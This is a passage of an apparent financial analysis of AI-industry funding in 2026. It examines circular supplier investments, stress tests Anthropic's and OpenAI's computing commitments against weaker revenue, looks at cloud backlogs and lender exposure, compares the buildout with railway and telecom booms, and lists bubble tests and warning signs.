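Gee argues that many investments in AI are round trips, in which a supplier's money comes back to it as sales, so adding up the announced amounts overstates the new capital. He also thinks these deals amplify booms and slumps, because suppliers look richer and invest more when a lab's value rises, and lose both sales and investment value when it falls.

Amazon owns part of Anthropic, rents computers to it and sells its models. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, EconoTimes reports. Kahn points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while its computing commitments remain. If many left, Amazon would earn less from selling Claude, its shares in Anthropic would lose value, and Anthropic might be unable to pay for the computers it rents.

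Companies can be financially exposed to a lab even if they own no stake in it. Newton reports that OpenAI accounts for roughly half of Oracle's $638 billion in signed contracts, and that S&P mentioned this dependence when it lowered Oracle's credit rating.

Nvidia says in its filing that neoclouds and labs currently can't obtain the long-term contracts and investment-grade financing they need to grow. This gives critics some support, because it means Nvidia's help probably leads these customers to buy more chips than they otherwise would. But Nvidia also reports supply constraints, so until the shortage ends, its help may affect who gets the chips more than how many it sells.

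Gee also argues that investors' money lets labs charge too little, which creates usage that would disappear at higher prices. This argument was more convincing in April than it is now, at least for Anthropic, which has since reported two quarters of positive adjusted income. It still applies to OpenAI, which is losing money.

Defenders reply that suppliers have long financed their customers. Gee himself mentions Apple's investments in its suppliers and Amazon's free cloud credits for start-ups, and notes that Nvidia earns real cash from its chip sales. Newton calls circular deals "neither fraud nor unusual", provided nobody misrepresents them to attract outside money. A less encouraging precedent is the telecom equipment makers, which also lent heavily to customers before the crash of the early 2000s.

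A better defence is that people outside the industry pay for the final product. The businesses that buy Claude through Amazon do not get their money from Amazon's investment in Anthropic. If these customers spend enough, their payments can cover the cost of the buildout, regardless of who financed the first chips.

Suppliers may also be better lenders than banks because they know the equipment well. Nvidia can use unsold capacity for its own research, and has already committed $29 billion to cloud services for that purpose. A bank that repossessed the chips would have to find someone to rent them. This advantage is weakest in a glut, when Nvidia would have to pay for unsold capacity while its chip sales were falling.

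Nvidia has a motive besides the return on its investments. Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) reports that Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, defended the investments partly as a way to ensure that all the top models run on Nvidia's chips. "We run OpenAI, we run Anthropic, we run xAI," he said. To keep a customer, Nvidia may accept a worse deal than an independent investor would, so its willingness to invest is weaker evidence that a neocloud is sound.

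### Who pays for Nvidia's sales

To judge how circular a supplier's sales are, ask where its buyers got the money:

1. **The buyer's customers:** The buyer pays from what its own business earns.
2. **Independent outside capital:** Lenders or shareholders provide the money and bear the loss if the buyer fails.
3. **The supplier:** It buys the buyer's shares, lends it money or lets it pay late.

A bank loan that the supplier guarantees does not count as independent, because the supplier bears at least part of the risk.

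A quick version of the test compares a supplier's investment in a customer with what that customer has promised to buy from it. Amazon's $18 billion investment is 16 percent of Anthropic's $110 billion purchase commitment, and Microsoft's $13 billion is 5 percent of OpenAI's $250 billion. The labs must find the rest elsewhere. Anthropic's revenue currently covers its computing bill. OpenAI's revenue covers about 48 percent of its costs, and it depends on investors for the rest.

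Nvidia discloses enough for a rough version of the full test. Its revenue was $177.8 billion in the six months to July, including $91.8 billion from hyperscalers. The table is based on two assumptions. The first is that hyperscalers paid for 87 percent of their purchases from their own operating cash, as the four largest did for their capex in the third quarter. The second is that all the money Nvidia spent on shares came back as orders from neoclouds and other businesses, which gives the highest possible figure for Nvidia's contribution through shares.

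| Source of Nvidia's revenue | $ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' operating cash | 80 | 45% |
| Hyperscalers' outside capital | 12 | 7% |
| Buyers of PC, workstation and other non-data-centre products | 14 | 8% |
| Neoclouds and other businesses, from customers or outside capital | 30 | 17% |
| Nvidia's own share purchases, at most | 42 | 24% |

Nvidia's own money probably paid for much less than 24 percent of its sales. Some of the companies it invested in are not customers, and those that buy from Nvidia must also pay for staff, buildings and electricity. If half the money went to customers and they spent half of that on Nvidia's products, it would have paid for 6 percent of sales.

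Nvidia also provides a small amount of financing by now giving some financially strong customers up to a year to pay. Unpaid bills rose from 56 percent of a quarter's revenue in January to 66 percent in July, equivalent to about $9 billion of extra credit, or 5 percent of the half-year's sales. Even after counting this credit and the highest figure for share purchases, customers and other investors paid for about 70 percent of Nvidia's sales.

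The test is less clear when we trace where the customers' own cash came from. Nvidia estimates that one "AI research and deployment company", presumably OpenAI, contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by renting computers from Nvidia's customers. In the table, that rent appears as hyperscalers' operating cash, although much of the money came from OpenAI's investors, some of whom are suppliers.

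The table also omits Nvidia's promises to rent unsold capacity, because Nvidia owes nothing until a neocloud has computers it can't rent out. Some neoclouds may have been able to borrow only because of such a promise. Nvidia doesn't disclose how many of its sales depended on these promises, so it's uncertain how much of the outside capital was independent of Nvidia.

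## Testing the plan against weaker revenue

Nvidia has not had to pay on any of its guarantees because the labs are still paying their own bills. A stress test estimates how long a lab's cash would last if sales fell to a bad but possible level while its contractual payments stayed the same.

Anthropic has disclosed enough to test its plan against weaker revenue. Kahn reports that its customers can leave at short notice while much of its computing bill stays the same, so it now offers lower prices to customers who commit to a minimum spend over several years. Its signed contracts rose from $10.8 billion in June to $13.8 billion in September, which is still less than one quarter's revenue.

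Sales can also fall for reasons unrelated to demand. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying its two most advanced models to any foreigner. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Its revenue kept growing, but a long ban would have reduced sales without reducing its computing bills.

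### Half the planned revenue

Anthropic has not published a revenue plan, so the test needs some assumptions:

- The plan is for revenue of 1.7 times committed computing costs, the ratio in the third quarter of 2026.
- Anthropic pays the full $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030 and signs nothing new.
- Other cash costs stay at the third quarter's pace, $18 billion a year.
- Reserves are $264 billion. This is the $146.6 billion of cash, investments and credit from the end of September, plus $117.6 billion from November's share sales. The public listing brought in $91.6 billion of that, and seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought the other $26.0 billion privately (Anthropic).

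| $ billion | October 2026 to September 2027 | Average year, October 2027 to December 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Planned revenue | 120.2 | 199.2 |
| Half the planned revenue | 60.1 | 99.6 |
| Committed computing | −70.7 | −117.2 |
| Other cash costs | −18.0 | −18.0 |
| **Shortfall** | **−28.6** | **−35.6** |

The shortfall adds up to $144 billion by the end of 2030, which would leave Anthropic with $120 billion. If its reserves were only $200 billion, the lower estimate, it would have $56 billion left. Anthropic can afford this mainly because it has spent little of its investors' money. Mowshowitz calculates that before the listing it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

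Half the plan is a severe outcome in the first year, when it means sales a quarter below October's pace. After that it requires revenue of about $100 billion a year, which is more than Anthropic earns now. Two other cases show what happens without that growth:

| Revenue | First-year shortfall | Yearly shortfall after that | $264 billion of reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at October's pace, $81 billion | $8 billion | $54 billion | $80 billion left at the end of 2030 |
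| Falls to half of October's pace, $40.5 billion | $48 billion | $95 billion | Gone around the start of 2030 |

With $200 billion of reserves, the money in the second case would run out in spring 2029. These dates are approximate because they use yearly averages, while payments probably start lower and rise.

Some of the reserves may also be hard to use in a crisis, because banks often attach conditions to credit. Suppliers' promises of more money have similar limits. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic can request up to $20 billion from Google if it meets revenue targets, but Google may delay the money if Anthropic misses them. Amazon's further $15 billion arrives in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity, which a lab with weak sales would have less reason to expand. Broadcom's notes could postpone up to $42 billion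 of chip rent, but at 9 percent interest or more.

### Which contracts Anthropic could cut

Anthropic must pay at least $44.9 billion to Microsoft, $110.0 billion to Amazon and $121.3 billion to Google, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must generally pay the difference. Zinner explains that Anthropic can end any of the three agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. It can also cancel Microsoft capacity that never arrives. Payments are due only as the cloud companies deliver capacity, so late construction would give Anthropic some relief.

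SpaceX's capacity is easier for Anthropic to give up. Anthropic's payments under two agreements should reach about $3.1 billion a month in December 2026. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that Anthropic can give notice on one agreement from January 2027 and leave by early April, and give notice on the other from March and leave by the end of May. SpaceX has the same right to end the agreements. Elon Musk wrote of the original deal that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's."

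Leaving SpaceX may not reduce the shortfall in the table, though. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) shows SpaceX separately and puts longer-term commitments at $45.8 billion for the year to September 2027. The test uses $70.7 billion, and the difference of about $25 billion equals about eight months of SpaceX payments. The $70.7 billion may therefore include SpaceX only up to the exit dates. If so, it already assumes that Anthropic leaves, and staying until September 2027 would add $12 billion to $19 billion.

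Cape Fear Advisors also count $213.8 billion of commitments that either allow termination or depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals. Only $4.3 billion of this falls due by September 2027, so cutting it would hardly help in the first year. If the rest is spread over time in the same proportion as Anthropic's other payments, about $30 billion a year falls due before 2031, and cancelling it could cover most of the $36 billion yearly shortfall. But Anthropic can't choose to cancel all of it, because some contracts lapse only if the supplier fails to get its financing or permits.

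These commitments have grown quickly. In September, *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (KSL) reported that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion with six partners. The $900.9 billion total from November covers more contracts, so only part of the increase comes from new commitments. According to Rijo, the Google minimum alone rose by almost $7 billion in the week between two versions of the prospectus. Dario Amodei has defended buying early, arguing that a lab without enough computers could lose customers to competitors (EconoTimes).

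OpenAI would fail a much milder test. If its revenue stayed at $50 billion a year and its commitments averaged $188 billion a year, it would be $138 billion short each year before paying any staff. The $122 billion it raised in March 2026 would cover less than 11 months of that shortfall. OpenAI's payments probably start below the average, so the money would last longer than this, but the company depends on investors even if its plan succeeds.

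### Backlogs that rest on two labs

A cloud company's *backlog* is contracted revenue it has not yet earned. If a lab cannot pay, the company will never earn part of that backlog, though it may already have borrowed to build the data centre.

| Backlog | Total | Owed by OpenAI | Owed by Anthropic | Combined share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Microsoft and Google | $1.69 trillion | $250 billion | $276 billion | About 31% |
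| Oracle | $664 billion | About $319 billion | No separate figure | About 48% |
| CoreWeave | $132.5 billion | No separate figure | No separate figure | Unknown |

The 31 percent is a rough estimate. OpenAI has already spent some of its $250 billion commitment to Microsoft, which lowers the share, while any contracts it has with Amazon or Google would raise it. Oracle's total comes from *Oracle Surges 7% as AI Cloud Backlog Hits $664B* (Moadel, 2026), and OpenAI's part is half of Oracle's previous, slightly smaller backlog. CoreWeave's backlog includes $10.0 billion of deferred revenue, according to *Revenue Backlog vs RPO* (Sean, 2026). Deferred revenue is usually money customers have paid in advance, so that part is fairly safe.

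Oracle has the most to lose of the large companies. If OpenAI's $319 billion is due over five years, or $64 billion a year, and OpenAI pays only half, Oracle would lose $32 billion a year. Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2029 implies that Oracle will have revenue of about $200 billion and depreciation of $56 billion. The loss would reduce that revenue by 16 percent but leave depreciation unchanged, because Oracle would already own the computers.

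Smaller builders depend even more on the labs. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the labs' largest commitments with the yearly revenue of the companies that hold them. The commitment is 9.9 times yearly revenue for Oracle, 2,057 times for the developer SB Energy and 3,133 times for the neocloud Nscale. Companies like SB Energy and Nscale have almost no other income to repay a loan if the lab leaves.

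Investors saw a small example of this on 8 October, when the Financial Times corrected its run-rate figure for OpenAI. CoreWeave's shares fell 8 percent during the day, Oracle's 6 percent, Broadcom's 5 percent and Nvidia's 3 percent. Intel's also fell 6 percent, though it depends much less on OpenAI, so some of the selling was probably general nervousness about technology shares.

### From neoclouds to lenders and chipmakers

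In the earlier example, a neocloud borrows $75 over four years to help buy $100 of chips, and owes $25.50 on the loan in the first year. A lab pays $35 a year to rent the chips, and running them costs $5.

| What the lab does | Cash before the loan payment | After the loan payment |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps paying | $30.00 | +$4.50 |
| Leaves; chips stand empty for three months, then rent at the old price | $21.25 | −$4.25 |
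| Leaves; chips stand empty for three months, then rent for 30 percent less | $13.40 | −$12.10 |

A neocloud with some savings could survive the first departure from the plan. In the last case, it would probably default unless its owners added money. After one year, the neocloud owes the lender $56. If the chips sell for $70, the lender loses nothing, but if several neoclouds fail together and the chips sell for only $50, the lender loses $6.

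The labs' suppliers would bear some of the lenders' losses. Epoch AI describes deals in which Broadcom and Google have agreed to absorb part of the loss if Anthropic or the neocloud Fluidstack stops paying. These guarantees make the loans cheaper, but Google could lose rent, the value of its Anthropic shares and the guarantee money at once.

Chipmakers would lose orders even if the labs kept all their computers and only added fewer new ones than expected. Patel expects the world to add 50 gigawatts in 2027, with 20 to 25 going to OpenAI and Anthropic. If the two labs took only half their share and nobody else took the rest, cloud companies would need 10 to 12.5 fewer gigawatts. At $22.4 billion of servers per gigawatt, they would cut orders by $224 billion to $280 billion, or 24 to 30 percent of the server spending that TrendForce forecasts.

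### What would soften the losses

While computing is scarce, owners can rent a failing lab's computers to the competitors that win its customers. This protects owners least when businesses in general spend less on AI, because both labs would then give up computers while other buyers were also cutting back.

**Owners can delay unfinished sites.** An owner who has not yet bought the servers can save more than half the cost, but the chipmaker loses the order.

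**A richer partner could rescue a lab.** Covering Anthropic's $36 billion yearly shortfall would take a fifth of Alphabet's operating cash flow. Google might consider that worthwhile to protect a $121.3 billion contract and its Anthropic shares. It would have to borrow, since its free cash flow is already negative. Its agreement with Anthropic limits its stake to 14.99 percent, but Zinner notes that Google can waive the limit. OpenAI would be much harder to save, because Microsoft's free cash flow, about $74 billion a year at its latest pace, is roughly half of OpenAI's $138 billion shortfall in the test.

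A rescue is also less certain than a guarantee. The partner would have to decide whether to help during a slump, when its own cloud sales were weakening and its shareholders were probably asking it to spend less. Amazon could even take cash out of Anthropic. It holds $6.2 billion of old loans, which it can choose to recover at maturity by deducting them from what it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements.

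### Railways and telecoms

Investors have overbuilt useful infrastructure before. The historical figures here are approximate.

| | Peak yearly spending | Main funding | Losses | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | 6–7% of British GDP | Shares that buyers paid for in instalments | Share prices fell by about two-thirds from 1845 to 1850 | Much of the network ran for over a century |
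| American railroads, late 1800s | Several percent of US GDP | Bonds, many sold in Europe, and land grants | Owners of about a quarter of the track went bankrupt after the panic of 1893 | New owners kept most lines running |
| American telecoms, around 2000 | About 1% of US GDP | Bonds, shares, bank loans and supplier credit | About $2 trillion of share value; WorldCom and Global Crossing failed | Internet companies later used the cheap fibre |
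| AI, 2027 | 1.8% of world GDP, if spending reaches $2 trillion | About half from companies' own cash | Unknown | Unknown |

The AI percentage looks too small because it is a share of world output. The four largest American spenders alone expect to invest a little over 2 percent of US GDP in 2026, though some of that goes abroad. By this measure, AI investment exceeds that of the telecom boom but is well below that of the British railways.

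Today's spenders are also much stronger financially than the telecom companies were. The largest telecom projects cost $10 billion to $14 billion each, or $19 billion to $26 billion in 2025 prices. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion in one quarter, mostly from its own operating cash flow. Most telecom fibre carried no traffic when the crash came, whereas demand for cloud computing now exceeds capacity. The neoclouds and developers that borrow against revenue from one or two customers most closely resemble the telecom companies.

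The comparison also understates the risk of the AI buildout. A railway embankment or a strand of fibre could sit unused for years and still be useful when demand arrived, and new equipment at each end let the same fibre carry more data. A chip bought in 2027 will be old by 2032 whether or not anyone has used it. In the earlier example, $1.2 trillion of a $2 trillion buildout is equipment that lasts five years. After a five-year slump, that equipment would have no book value and the buildings and power plants would be worth about $600 billion, so buyers of the failed projects would get less than a third of the value investors had paid for.

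A short chip life makes a glut end sooner. If a fifth of the chips retire each year and nobody orders more, a quarter of the supply disappears in about 15 months. The owners of the remaining chips would recover fairly quickly, but Nvidia and TSMC would have almost no AI orders in the meantime.

Wang and Chen accept that the internet changed the economy and that investors still paid far too much for many internet companies. They also cite research on earlier booms, which found that a steep rise in an industry's share prices makes a crash more likely but does not necessarily lower average returns. This history is a good reason to expect some large failures, but a much weaker reason to expect the buildout as a whole to lose money.

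### What central banks have warned about

Central banks worry most about the shift from paying for the buildout with company profits to paying for it with debt. Woodward and Rogoyski cite *Financing the AI boom: from cash flows to debt*, a January 2026 bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. The European Central Bank has since drawn parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles. The subprime parallel is more worrying for lenders, because many of them did not know who would bear the losses in that crisis. The trillions of dollars in leases and guarantees that AI companies don't report as debt could create similar confusion.

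The Federal Reserve puts the largest American banks' exposure at close to $1 trillion. If a tenth of that defaulted and the banks recovered half, they would lose $50 billion. They earn well over $100 billion a year, so the loss would hurt but would not threaten most of them. Private credit funds, which hold some of the riskier loans, could stop lending for new construction long before any bank was in danger.

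Shareholders could lose far more. Anthropic sold about 5 percent of itself for $93.5 billion, which values the company at roughly $1.9 trillion. If that value halved, its shareholders would lose more than $900 billion, and some would spend less. But shareholders can't demand repayment, so a fall in share prices is less likely to spread through the banks than a wave of loan defaults would be.

### How to test for a bubble

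Wang and Chen propose combining five kinds of evidence about each company: how much it depends on AI, what its future cash flows are worth, how its share price has moved, how much hype and new share issuance there has been, and whether its capex can pay for itself. They describe tests for these but don't run a full empirical study, so their conclusions come from reviewing existing evidence.

Their valuation test compares a price P with an estimate F of what the asset's future cash is worth:

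residual exuberance = log P − log F

If a share costs $150 and its future cash is worth $100, the result is 0.41. A high number that keeps rising is a warning, but the number depends heavily on F. For OpenAI and Anthropic, Peterson's calculations showed that lowering the required return from 15 to 10 percent more than halves the revenue needed to justify the same price. Two careful analysts could therefore disagree about whether the labs are overvalued.

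Other tests use only prices. The SADF test estimates how each price depends on the one before it:

price today = a + b × previous price + random change

When b is above 1, each rise tends to produce a larger one, which cannot last. The test repeats the estimate over longer and longer periods and picks out the strongest sign of this pattern. A variant, GSADF, also changes the starting date, so it can detect several bubbles in one series. The LPPL method searches for prices that grow ever faster while swinging at shorter and shorter intervals, and estimates when the pattern must break. These methods can detect an unstable price, but soaring profits can produce a similar curve. They also need a long record, and Anthropic's shares have traded only since 19 November.

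Wang and Chen find "localized bubble dynamics" around a real technological revolution. They see the most danger in highly valued private labs, AI application companies with thin profits, and speculative data-centre projects. They think the largest listed infrastructure companies are better supported by actual revenue and high margins. They wrote in May, before Anthropic reported most of its 2026 revenue, so their concern about labs now fits OpenAI better than Anthropic. But some of the revenue that supports Nvidia and Oracle comes from the labs they consider fragile.

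### Warning signs

| Sign | Latest reading | What would be worse |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's run-rate | $81 billion in October, up 14% in a month | Revenue below $89 billion in the year to September 2027, when costs would exceed it |
| OpenAI's run-rate | About $50 billion, flat from September to November | No growth as new computing bills arrive |
| Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing | 1.7, down from 2.08 | Below about 1.4, where other cash costs use up the rest |
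| Rents for AI chips | More than 40% above February's low at the last reading | A steady fall as new data centres open |
| Free cash flow of the four largest cloud companies | −$27 billion in the third quarter | A larger deficit while cloud sales slow |
| Credit markets | CoreWeave's bonds fell in October; average spreads on safer companies are below 0.8 points | Higher spreads for Amazon and Alphabet too |
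| Nvidia's guarantees | $118 billion, with no payments by 25 October | A first payment |
| Forecasts of accelerator spending in 2027 | SemiAnalysis cut its forecast by 19% in November | More cuts because of weak sales rather than late construction |

OpenAI's flat revenue is the worst of these readings, since its commitments assume rapid growth. Chip rents are the best sign for the whole industry. A lab's revenue can fall because its customers have moved to a competitor, but if rents fall too, there are probably too many computers for the work available. Anthropic can leave SpaceX from January, and its decision will provide another clue. If it gives notice and moves to cheaper long-term capacity, its costs will fall. If it leaves without replacing the computers, it probably expects to sell less than it planned.
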